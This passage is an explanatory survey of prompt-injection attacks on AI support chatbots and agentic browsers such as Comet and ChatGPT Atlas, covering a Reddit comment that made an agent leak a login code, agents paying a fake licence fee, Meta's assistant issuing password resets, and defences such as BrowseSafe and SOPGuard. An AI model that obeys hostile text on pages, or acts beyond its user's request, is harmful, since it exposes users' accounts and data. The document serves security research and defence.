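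The team reported the history flaw to all eight vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December the most popular plugin had moved its histories to the server and introduced stricter prompts, so the 55% figure from live sites applies to the plugin before those changes. The vendor of the second most popular plugin kept the flaw, saying that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, but the plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the study came out. About 5,700 sites were still on plugins with the flaw, based on April 2025 counts.

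Kaya and colleagues told only the two biggest vendors about the danger from scraped reviews, and neither had acted on it. An outsider can verify that a vendor has fixed a forged-history flaw. Separating customers' text from the site owner's takes work on every site and may make the chatbot less useful, since shoppers want to know what reviewers complained about.

### What a misled chatbot can reach

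If a chatbot can only produce text, its owner risks a larger bill and some embarrassment. A more determined customer may try to persuade a service agent to do something that profits the customer, and *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) presents a benchmark for this threat.

The Eurostar case divided opinion on how serious text-only failures are. Pen Test Partners acknowledged that no other customer's data was exposed, but warned of the consequences once the chatbot could handle bookings. A critique on the site mldangelo objects that the firm demonstrated no unauthorised access or concrete harm, and that severity depends on what a model is allowed to access. That seems right for the chatbot as it stood, but the firm's warning was about where these products are heading.

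Even text can do damage if the site displays it carelessly. Lenovo's support chatbot could produce output that ran as code in a browser, which let attackers steal session cookies and possibly reach company systems, according to OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). Lenovo has patched the flaw. This is a form of cross-site scripting, and the older defence of treating output as untrusted before displaying it works here too.

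An attack on a chatbot can do more harm if the chatbot has tools. The most popular plugin in the study introduced tools in February 2025, and by April Kaya and colleagues had found 144 chatbots that used them. The most common ready-made tools were web search and appointment booking, while 42 chatbots had custom tools that the site's developers had written. Leaked descriptions of these custom tools mentioned database access, order lookups and password recovery.

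An attacker can also use a chatbot's tools to exploit the company's reputation and deceive people who never visited its site. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti found support chatbots that a visitor could induce to send other people deceptive emails from the company's own address. Companies paid him more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting such flaws.

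A chatbot can expose other customers' data if it can look that data up or if the owner put it in the reference material. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that gave out email addresses and past conversations with customer service, and none of the plugins offered a way to filter such details. A breach can also spread between chatbots that share infrastructure. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. Someone who had compromised one chatbot could use the flaw to monitor its conversations and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same project. Google fixed the flaw in June 2026 and knew of no customers harmed by it.

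The largest known loss came from Meta's support assistant for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Anyone could ask it for help with any account, and it could start a password reset. In spring 2026 it sent reset links to addresses that the accounts' owners had never verified. This Week in Security, citing Meta's breach notice, reports that attackers took over at least 20,225 accounts and could read direct messages and dates of birth. The attacks went on for nearly seven weeks before Meta switched the chatbot off, according to The Decoder.

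In a notice quoted by TechRound, Meta maintains that the assistant worked as designed and blames a bug in separate code for the missing email check. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, since the attackers simply asked, and faults Meta for giving a support chatbot the power to hand over an account. In both explanations, the failure did not depend on how well the model resisted trickery. Under the rule of thumb that David C cites, the assistant should have had no more power over an account than the stranger typing to it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers said they failed against accounts with a second login factor, because those accounts required something the chatbot could not supply.

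In all these cases the owner is honest and an outsider causes the trouble. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* examines a chatbot whose owner tells it to use fluent advice to steer customers against their own interests. Assuming an honest owner excludes this case, and the instruction hierarchy ranks the owner's instructions above the customer's.

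## Perplexity Comet, an assistant that reads any page a user visits

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can read any page its user opens, whereas a site's own chatbot reads only one company's pages. Comet's assistant can also go to other sites and click and type there, using accounts the user has already logged in to.

### A comment on a Reddit post

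Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025) that a stranger's comment could make Comet act against its user. Both worked for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building a similar agent. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, so the rivalry gives little reason to doubt the finding.

In a demonstration, the user only opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise the page. A comment on the post contained text that misled the assistant, and anyone who could comment could have written it. The assistant could access the user's Perplexity account and logged-in Gmail, and could post on Reddit as the user. It replied to the comment with the user's email address and a one-time login code, which were enough for the commenter to take over the Perplexity account.

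Chaikin and Sahib blame Comet for passing part of the page to the model without distinguishing the page's words from the user's request. The same-origin policy did not help, because no script read another site's data.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the flaw and reported it again.

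Perplexity had probably known about this kind of danger for some time. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity hired the security firm to test the browser before launch, and the testers found four ways to get private information out of a user's Gmail through the assistant.

Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes a flaw Brave reported on 1 October, which let hostile text reach Comet through an image of the page. Later that month, the security company Zenity Labs told Perplexity that a calendar entry could trick Comet into leaking files from the user's computer. Particle News' *researchers detail calendar invite hijacks in agentic browsers after comet fix* reports that Zenity bypassed the first fix, made in January 2026, and that a second fix in February blocked the bypass.

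*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a retrospective by one of Brave's researchers, argues that the whole industry has this problem. It adds that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

Brave had recommended that a browser keep the user's request separate from page content, check each proposed action against that request, and ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. It had also recommended keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as the task needs. Limiting the agent in this way would have helped most in the Reddit attack, because summarising a page doesn't require access to the user's email. Separating the request from page content is a weaker defence. Chaikin and Sahib themselves warn that once a model has received untrusted text, the browser must treat its output as unsafe, however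 clearly the input was labelled.

### Pages that belong to strangers

Perplexity's developers can't know which pages Comet will open, so they lack the advantage that Simon claimed for Page Agent. A shop's own agent can at least trust the shop's menus and delivery terms, but Comet may open a fraudster's page, where the menus may be as malicious as the comments.

Perplexity also cannot list the people who write on honest sites, or protect all of those sites the way a shop protects its own. Its developers could tell the assistant to trust nothing it reads, but it has to trust some text, such as the label on a "Search" button, to get anything done.

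The possible damage is also much greater, because an agent misled once can act on every site where the user is logged in. If it can read the user's inbox, it may also be able to open accounts where the user isn't logged in, because many sites send login codes and password resets by email.

### Seven layers and four trust zones

In May 2025, two months before Brave's discovery, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik published *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, which presents what they call the first end-to-end threat model for browsing agents. They divide an agent into seven layers, including the model, the data it takes in, the machines it runs on and the other agents it works with, and consider what could go wrong in each.

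Mudryi and colleagues then examined Browser Use, the open-source framework whose page-reading code Page Agent adapted. Browser Use placed text from web pages at the end of the model's input, where models tend to give it more weight. It also let users restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, but a bug in the address check let the agent visit other sites. They rated this flaw critical because the list was the project's only real security mechanism. Developers can fix such a bug and test the fix, which is much harder to do with a model's tendency to be misled by page text.

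In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a threat model that follows the movement of data instead. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four *trust zones*:

- the chat, where the agent keeps the conversation and plans its next step
- outside servers, mainly those of the company that runs the model
- the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data
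- the wider internet, including attackers' pages and files

Each of an agent's tools, such as one for opening a page or filling in a form, moves data between zones. Trail of Bits distinguishes four kinds of transfer, and the Reddit demonstration involved all four.

| Crossing | What moves | In the Reddit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the chat | The stranger's comment |
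| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat | The email address and the login code |
| Reverse context in | The agent uses the chat to change something on a website | The request for a login code, and the reply under the user's name |
| Context out | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The reply, which the commenter could read |

The three crossings do the most damage in combination. Injection alone can make the agent tell the user something false. If the agent can also send requests, an attacker can learn what is in the chat, which may not be very private. If it can also bring in data from logged-in sites, the attacker can learn whatever the user could look up there. A browser maker can therefore prevent the worst result by blocking any one of the crossings. Blocking injection would mean keeping untrusted pages away from the agent, so the practical choice is between the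 other two.

Trail of Bits suggests keeping private data out by running the agent's tools in a separate browser with no logged-in accounts. Users could log in again there when a task requires it. The firm admits that this removes much of the convenience that makes agentic browsers attractive.

Its longer-term proposal would limit the requests an agent can send by extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one origin on the list, it could contact only that origin. With two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which page had influenced the model.

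Under this rule, Comet could not have opened Gmail after reading the Reddit post. But an agent that had read two airlines' fares could not then book either flight. The rule also does not prevent the leaks within a single origin that Zverev and colleagues warn about. Trail of Bits found such a leak in its tests, where a stranger who sent the user a direct message on Instagram could obtain the names of the user's contacts or parts of other messages. If the agent could write in Instagram's chat, it could send the data out that way.

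The firm tested several agentic browsers but did not name them because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so the results can't be attributed to Comet or any other product. The firm also found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. A misled agent could therefore open a page that exploits an unpatched flaw in the browser itself, a danger that the SPIDES threat model excludes.

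### BrowseSafe, a detector for hostile pages

Perplexity has added its own defences to Comet. Evoke Security (2025) lists user confirmation among them, for actions such as sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order. Comet also notifies the user when it detects something suspicious. The three example actions all change something, unlike reading an email, which exposed the login code in Brave's demonstration. Confirmation could still have stopped the leak if Comet had required it before posting the reply.

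In November 2025, Perplexity staff and Purdue University researchers published *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that tries to catch hostile text before the agent reads it. They trust only the agent itself and do not assume that a site's owner is honest. The attacker may own the site, have broken into it, or be an ordinary user who can post there.

#### The benchmark

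The team built a benchmark of 14,719 web pages, some harmless and some hostile, and kept 3,680 of them for testing. To make the pages realistic, they studied 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browsing agent with millions of users. They put text from real sites into eight page layout styles and planted hostile instructions in some of the pages. They also added harmless features that resemble an attack, such as hidden form fields and comments in the code. Without these, a detector could score well by treating any hidden text as hostile.

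They ran more than 20 detectors on the test pages and averaged their *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to hostile and harmless pages. Random guessing would score 50%. The average was about 90% on the few pages without lookalike features and about 81% on pages with three. It was about 91% for instructions in parts of the code that browsers don't display, and about 75% when a language model had worked the instruction into a visible paragraph. Text in other languages was also harder to detect, which suggests that many detectors rely on familiar English phrases.

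#### The defence

BrowseSafe uses the following steps:

1. Developers mark every tool that might return untrusted content, including tools that read the user's email, calendar and files.
2. When the agent uses a marked tool, the system removes any summary that an AI has added and examines the original content, because hostile text may already have influenced the summary.
3. It splits long pages into chunks, and a small language model checks them all at once while the agent plans its next step.
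4. If any chunk looks hostile, the system withholds the whole page. The agent receives a short notice that explains what happened without repeating the hostile text.

Zhang and colleagues also propose sending doubtful cases to a slower, more capable model. This arrangement has an advantage over telling the agent to ignore instructions, because the agent never sees a page that the detector blocks. But if the detector misses an attack, the agent receives the page as usual.

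#### What it caught and missed

The team trained the detector on the benchmark's other 11,039 pages. It caught 84.1% of the hostile test pages, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. These two figures combine into an *F1 score* of 0.904, where 1 is perfect. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 but took more than 20 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller detector from another developer, scored at most 0.36 because it missed nearly four in five hostile pages.

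The comparison favours BrowseSafe because only its model had trained on pages of this kind. Zhang and colleagues say most of the other models would do at least as well after the same training. To test their detector on unfamiliar attacks, they retrained it several times, leaving out something different each time. It scored 0.935 on websites it hadn't seen and 0.863 on new types of attack, but only 0.788 when the hostile text was in a kind of position missing from its training.

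The detector missed about one hostile page in six, which is a lot when attackers can keep trying. Perplexity also released the model publicly, so attackers can study it too. The test used a fixed set of pages and did not measure how well the detector works against attackers who adapt to it.

BrowseSafe also examines only text, so it does not cover hostile text in screenshots, which Brave had reported as a working attack on Comet a month earlier. The detector would probably miss a fake review that contains no instruction.

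### Injected text on live pages

Brave, Zenity and Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks that they had prepared themselves, which doesn't show how often a browsing agent meets hostile text that somebody else has left for it. Khodayari and colleagues made the largest published count of such text. Three companies that sell security products or AI services also reported what they had found in 2026: Google, Palo Alto Networks (through its research team Unit 42), and Zscaler, in its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

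| Source | Sample | Method | Count | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines | Search for 3,963 known phrases, then manual review | 15,387 pieces of text on 11,722 pages | None on live systems; some models followed the text in a laboratory test |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Search for known phrases, then sorting by Gemini, then manual review | No totals; 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025 | None |
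| Unit 42 | The company's own monitoring data, of unstated size | Examination of detected pages | 13 described cases, and percentages by aim | None confirmed |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites that its researchers came across | Examination of each site, then tests on 26 models | Two campaigns and 11 web domains | Four models paid in a sandbox with no real money |

#### What the writers wanted

Such text is rare on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues found it on 9,676 pages in the main archive they searched, or about eight in every million. Most of it does not threaten an agent's user. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce rubbish, and many other pieces were meant to stop it from reusing the page or to reveal whether the visitor was a machine. Only 13 of the 15,387 pieces were meant to steal data.

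About half of the pieces were in HTTP headers, the metadata a server sends with a page. A scraper may read these headers, but an agent that works from the DOM or a screenshot normally doesn't, so fewer pages could mislead a browsing agent than the total suggests.

Google found a similar mix of pranks, attempts at self-promotion and requests to stay away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The 32% rise is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, since a few new pages can increase a small category by a third. Google expects attacks to become more common and more skilful as agents become more capable and therefore more valuable targets.

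Unit 42's account is more alarming, describing the technique as "actively weaponized". In its data, 28.6% of the text was meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. But Unit 42 grades severity by the requested action, so an instruction for an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if it has no chance of working. Attempts to get past AI content moderation make up 9.5% of the total in the report's text but 5.5% in its chart.

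The most determined case was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its owner had hidden text on the page to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 attempts on a page of this kind, but knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use.

#### A three-dollar licence

Zscaler came closest to testing live pages against agents that could spend money. The owner of one site disguised it as documentation for a programming library and told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The owner also filled the site with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would find it. Page owners like this one don't need to know who their victims are or post a comment on anyone else's site.

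Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A real agent with a spending limit or a confirmation step might have stopped, so the result measures how easily the models were misled without such safeguards.

The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted it as genuine when the agent also had DeBank's official site for comparison. Without that site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in a test that included other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake. Giving an agent a reliable source to compare against therefore seems to help, at least with impersonation.

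The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received payments, but they don't show that any agent was tricked into paying. The payments were larger than the site requested and may have come from earlier frauds, and the site also asks human visitors to pay. Zscaler and Unit 42 both list a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes, so adding their cases together would count it twice.

#### What rarity means for a detector

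The low numbers are a problem for systems such as BrowseSafe. About half of the pages in its test were hostile, far more than on the real web. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless pages, the rate Zhang and colleagues aimed for when they set the threshold. In a million pages like those in the archive, about eight would contain injected text. The detector would catch about seven of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

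Each false alarm stops the agent from reading a harmless page. If a task involves reading 50 pages and the errors are independent, the agent would hit at least one false alarm in about 40% of such tasks. The rate may be lower on ordinary pages, since the benchmark includes many harmless features that resemble attacks. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would cause more false alarms.

#### Places the searches did not reach

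The counts also leave out many of the places where an attack on a particular person would appear. The archive that Google and Khodayari and colleagues searched omits most social media and anything behind a login. An attacker can reach one user's agent through a private message, such as the calendar invitation in Zenity's report or the Instagram direct message that Trail of Bits used, and no search of public pages would find it.

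## Two tests of agentic browsers against the same-origin policy

Two university groups have since tested agentic browsers and named them, whereas Trail of Bits did not name the ones it tested. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers in late January and early February 2026. In June, a team from Duke, Stanford and Berkeley followed with a larger benchmark and a proposed defence.

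Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, assumed that attackers will sometimes mislead an agent, and looked at what each browser would then let the agent do. They were not trying to find out which agent is easiest to mislead.

### What each agent could read

The researchers built test pages about an invented person called Alice, each naming different animals that she likes, and asked the agents which animals they were. One page mentioned horses only inside an iframe, so an agent that answered "horses" had read the iframe. Other pages checked whether the agent could read a second tab, text the user had typed, or text that the browser doesn't display. If an agent failed, the researchers repeated the attempt at least three times in new chats and counted a single success as a yes.

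The table has eight rows for seven products because OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas had two modes. The assistant answered questions about the open page in the ordinary mode, and could also click and type in Agent Mode.

| Browser | Reads iframes from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads what the user has typed | Types on the page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
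| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Yes | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, including passwords | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, including passwords | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
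| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except passwords |

The four agents that read iframes from other origins are also the four that type on pages. Users may well expect a page summary to cover the embedded parts, and an agent needs to type to book anything. But an agent with both abilities can read data from one origin and write it into a page from another.

The other agents were stricter than the same-origin policy requires, because they ignored even iframes from the page's own origin. Firefox AI Mode was the most limited. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, Firefox shows a prompt containing the outer page's text in the chat, and the model receives only that prompt. Copilot seemed not to detect iframes, but it was the only agent that read open tabs from other origins without prompting the user. It couldn't type on any page, so a hostile page would have had few ways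 to get that information out.

Every agent saw pages as the logged-in user sees them. Two of them, Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode, could also read a password that the browser displayed as dots.

These results show what the agents did, not necessarily what they can do. An agent may leave out an iframe's text because the browser never sends it or because developers trained the agent to hold back, and the tests didn't always show which. Atlas's ordinary mode sometimes included iframe text in its summaries in early trials but never did in the final trials, so the restriction may have come from the model. This matters because an attacker may find wording that overcomes a trained refusal, whereas nothing on a page can give an agent a capability it lacks.

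A browser's position in the table can also change with a single release. Gemini could not type on pages when the tests began, but it could after Google released its Auto Browse feature in late January.

### From access to theft

Suppose a webmail site shows an advert in an iframe. The same-origin policy stops the advert's script from reading the user's mail. But if the user asks a browsing agent to summarise the page, the agent reads both the mail and the advert. If the advert's text misleads the agent, the agent can send the mail to the advertiser, even though the browser still blocks the advert's script from reading it.

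Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in an agentic browser, the same-origin policy's strength is "reduced to the strength of the agent's defenses against prompt injections". This makes the policy much weaker, because browser makers have enforced it in code since 1995 and spent decades finding its gaps, whereas an agent's resistance to injection depends largely on training.

They demonstrated the theft on one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. An outer page obtained the text of an iframe from another origin, and an iframe obtained the text of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying in practice because many sites with private data carry adverts in iframes. The first is harder to exploit because sites with private data usually block other sites from embedding them, or the browser withholds the user's cookies when they are embedded.

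The study demonstrated a working theft only in Atlas in Agent Mode, which complied when the user told it to do whatever a test page asked. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused the same instruction, although all three could read across origins and type on pages. The model's refusal was therefore the main remaining obstacle to theft in those three browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not look for more persuasive text, since their subject was the design of the browsers.

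The same access would let a misled agent act on another site, for instance by submitting a form there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested a harmless version of this attack on Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code in pages because it is an extension. They used an iframe to get the agent to change the text of the outer page, but the agent did so only after the user confirmed the action.

### Facts that outlive the page

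Agentic browsers can also carry information between origins through their memory of past chats. Near the end of the experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet for all the animals Alice likes. It correctly listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages on different sites. Atlas and Gemini also used earlier chats, though Atlas was less reliable and sometimes attributed a fact to the wrong page.

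A dishonest page could exploit this without containing any instruction, for instance by imitating the user's bank and giving a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the fake while the page is open. But if its memory keeps the number and not the source, the agent may offer that number weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe this as a risk and did not test it with a real phishing page, but the mixing it depends on did occur in their tests.

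In the University of Washington's account of the research, Roesner suggests that the mixing happens when agents revise and compress what they remember. If so, an agent that rejects a stranger's instruction on a page may later find it in memory with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab has since found that text planted in the files agents use as memory can affect both the current session and later ones, though the results vary between systems and models.

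### What the vendors did

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Microsoft helped fund the research, and its Copilot was among the safer products, though the paper also reports how freely Copilot reads tabs.

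OpenAI's objection has some merit. The demonstration used a simplified injection against Atlas, so it showed what happens once the agent obeys a page but gave little evidence of how often the agent would obey one in ordinary use. Even if no real attack has succeeded yet, the browser still needs protections that work when the agent does obey. The benchmark published in June also tested Atlas with ordinary user requests, and the agent often gave the data away.

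In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an option that turns off live browsing, Agent Mode and deep research in ChatGPT so that injected text has fewer ways to get data out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). OpenAI then retired Atlas. It scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates.

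Agentic browsing continues in the ChatGPT desktop app, which now has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. Both university studies came out before that change, so neither shows whether the new app keeps origins separate.

The vendors also responded differently to a separate weakness found by the security company LayerX. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the owner of a hostile page could get several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to reveal the user's login credentials. According to *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026), OpenAI patched Atlas, and Perplexity closed the report without a fix. Anthropic changed its Chrome extension, but LayerX found the change did not solve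 the problem.

### SOPBench, a count of leaks between origins

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that data could cross between origins, but ran too few trials to estimate how often it would. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure this. In each test, the user first asks the agent to do something on a *source page* that holds private data, such as checking a bank statement. The user then asks for an ordinary task, such as replying to a post, on a *destination page* from another origin, where an attacker has placed text. The test counts as a violation only if the agent writes the exact private data the attacker wanted onto the destination page.

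The agent can carry the bank's data to another site without an iframe or a second tab, because the data is already in its *interaction history*, the record of earlier steps that the model receives each time it chooses an action. This explains how Comet could do so even though it did not read tabs from other origins in the Washington tests.

The ten kinds of source page are shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, private messages, recruitment systems, document stores, health insurers and pharmacies. The five destinations are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations that GPT-5.4 wrote, so the tests exposed no real person's data. Wang and colleagues tested Comet, Atlas, the open-source browser BrowserOS, and two older research agents, VisualWebArena and SeeAct.

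To check that the imitations gave realistic results, the researchers also tested BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 on saved copies of real pages. It leaked data in 40–61% of runs on X, 63–84% on GitHub and 97–98% on Google Forms, close to its results on the imitations.

#### Owners and posters

SOPBench includes two kinds of attacker. On Google Forms, the attacker created the form and controls all of its questions. On the other four sites, the attacker is an ordinary user who can post a message or comment. The honest-owner assumption therefore holds for Reddit but not for the form. The table shows some of the violation rates for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, using text the researchers wrote by hand.

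| Destination | What the attacker controls | Data from a shop | Data from a bank | Data from private messages | Data from an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Forms | The whole form | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GitHub | An issue or comment | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| X | A post or reply | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Discord | A message | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Reddit | A post or comment | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

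Across all ten kinds of source page, attacks succeeded at rates of 0.81–1.00 on Google Forms and 0.03–0.42 on Reddit. The rest of the data suggests that the attacker's ownership of the form explains only part of this gap.

An attacker on either GitHub or Reddit can only post, yet the rate for bank data was 0.78 on GitHub and 0.27 on Reddit. The order can even reverse, as it did when SeeAct ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The rate was then higher on Reddit than on Google Forms for nine of the ten kinds of source page, and equal for the tenth.

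The user's task also differs between the sites. Forms collect information, so an agent filling one in may not treat a request for a policy number as suspicious. The same request looks out of place in a discussion thread, and the agent may be less likely to post private details in public. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. To isolate the effect of ownership, they would have needed to keep the page and task the same and change only how much of the page the attacker controlled.

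Wang and colleagues also used a language model to refine the wording of the attackers' text over repeated attempts, which raised the success rates on Reddit to 0.31–0.73 for the same browser and model. An attacker with time to experiment can therefore overcome much of the disadvantage of only being able to post.

SOPBench's "owner" also has less control than the owner of a fraudulent site. Someone who creates a Google form controls its questions, but Google controls the code and the origin. A fraudster with their own site controls all three. The benchmark may therefore understate how much full ownership helps an attacker, even though the gap between Forms and Reddit overstates the effect of the partial ownership it tested.

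#### Comet and Atlas

Wang and colleagues ran each combination of source and destination 100 times on the open-source agents. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each combination only three times. Three leaks in three runs are compatible with any true rate above about 30%, so the individual results for these two browsers mean little.

Across all ten kinds of source page, Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, 20 of 30 on Reddit and 12 of 30 on GitHub. BrowserOS, by contrast, leaked more often on GitHub than on Reddit. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With both models, it leaked in nearly every run on Google Forms.

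In the Washington study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for theft in Comet but no text that worked. In these runs, four months later, text that fitted its surroundings worked against Comet most of the time, though through the interaction history rather than an iframe. SOPBench tested five agents but not Chrome with Gemini or Claude for Chrome, so for those two there is still evidence only of the preconditions. Newer models have come out since, and the exact rates describe the products as of mid-2026.

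#### A leak with no attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with no attacker. They placed a source page in an iframe on the destination page, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box there. With all three models, BrowserOS wrote private data from the iframe into the text box every time.

The request almost guarantees the rate of 1.00, since the user asked for the whole page and the iframe was part of it. Many private sites also refuse to appear in other sites' iframes. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no attacker's text on either, it leaked nothing. The experiment shows that the agent doesn't notice the boundary between origins, but it doesn't estimate how often people will leak data by accident.

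#### Detectors on the same pages

A browser could instead try to recognise a hostile destination page before the agent reads it. Wang and colleagues ran five detectors on 100 hostile pages and 100 clean ones for each destination. BrowseSafe, which had missed about one hostile page in six in Perplexity's own test, missed 41–64% of these and raised false alarms on 7–39% of the clean pages. WebSentinel missed almost none, but on Google Forms it flagged 44% of the clean pages. No detector had low rates of both misses and false alarms, and none could have stopped the leak that occurred without an attacker.

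### SOPGuard, a check on where data came from

Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browsers to record where each piece of information came from and to limit how it moves between origins. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which does this, and added it to BrowserOS. Google instead uses Agent Origin Sets in Chrome, which limit the sites an agent may use for a task.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check a claim on a health insurer's site, and then to reply to a Reddit thread about dentists. A stranger's comment in the thread misleads the agent into putting the user's insurance number in the reply. SOPGuard would handle this as follows:

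1. **Label the data.** When the agent reads the insurer's page, SOPGuard saves the text in a separate database along with the page's origin. It later labels the thread's text with Reddit's origin in the same way.
2. **Carry the label along.** The agent summarises the claim for the user, and the summary includes the insurance number. SOPGuard asks the model which saved items the summary draws on, and gives the summary all of their labels. In general, if a new text draws on items with label sets O₁ to Oₙ, its own label set is O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ.
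3. **Compare before writing.** The agent is about to type its reply. SOPGuard looks up the reply's labels, or works them out as in the previous step, and finds both the insurer and Reddit. The destination is Reddit. Because one label differs from the destination's origin, SOPGuard stops the agent from typing.
4. **Ask the user.** A pop-up names the two origins and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny. The agent types the reply only if the user approves.

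If the reply had drawn only on the thread, SOPGuard would have allowed it without asking. SOPGuard checks which data the agent used, so a visit to the insurer doesn't prevent an ordinary comment later. This is its main advantage over the rule Trail of Bits proposed, under which an agent that has read pages from two origins can send no more requests.

#### Results

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in BrowserOS to 0.00, both with and without attackers. Tasks took 2.07–5.79% longer. With GPT-5.4, for example, the average time on Mind2Web, a standard set of web tasks, rose from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in how many tasks the agent completed, but they compared only five runs of each benchmark and could have missed a small drop. SOPGuard also makes extra calls to the model, and they do not report how much these cost.

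The result depends on the second step, in which the model decides where a text came from. Wang and colleagues tested this by having people label the origins of the agent's texts and comparing those labels with the model's. Their score is the number of origins in both sets of labels divided by the number in either, so 1 means a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins, and GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. Private data may get through if the model misses a label, and extra labels cause unnecessary pop-ups.

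An attacker can also try to mislead the model about the labels, which is a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases. Hand-written text hardly raised the violation rate, and refined text raised it slightly after many more attempts. The attacker's text has to make the agent both copy the data and misjudge its source. SOPGuard can often find the copied data in its database without querying the model.

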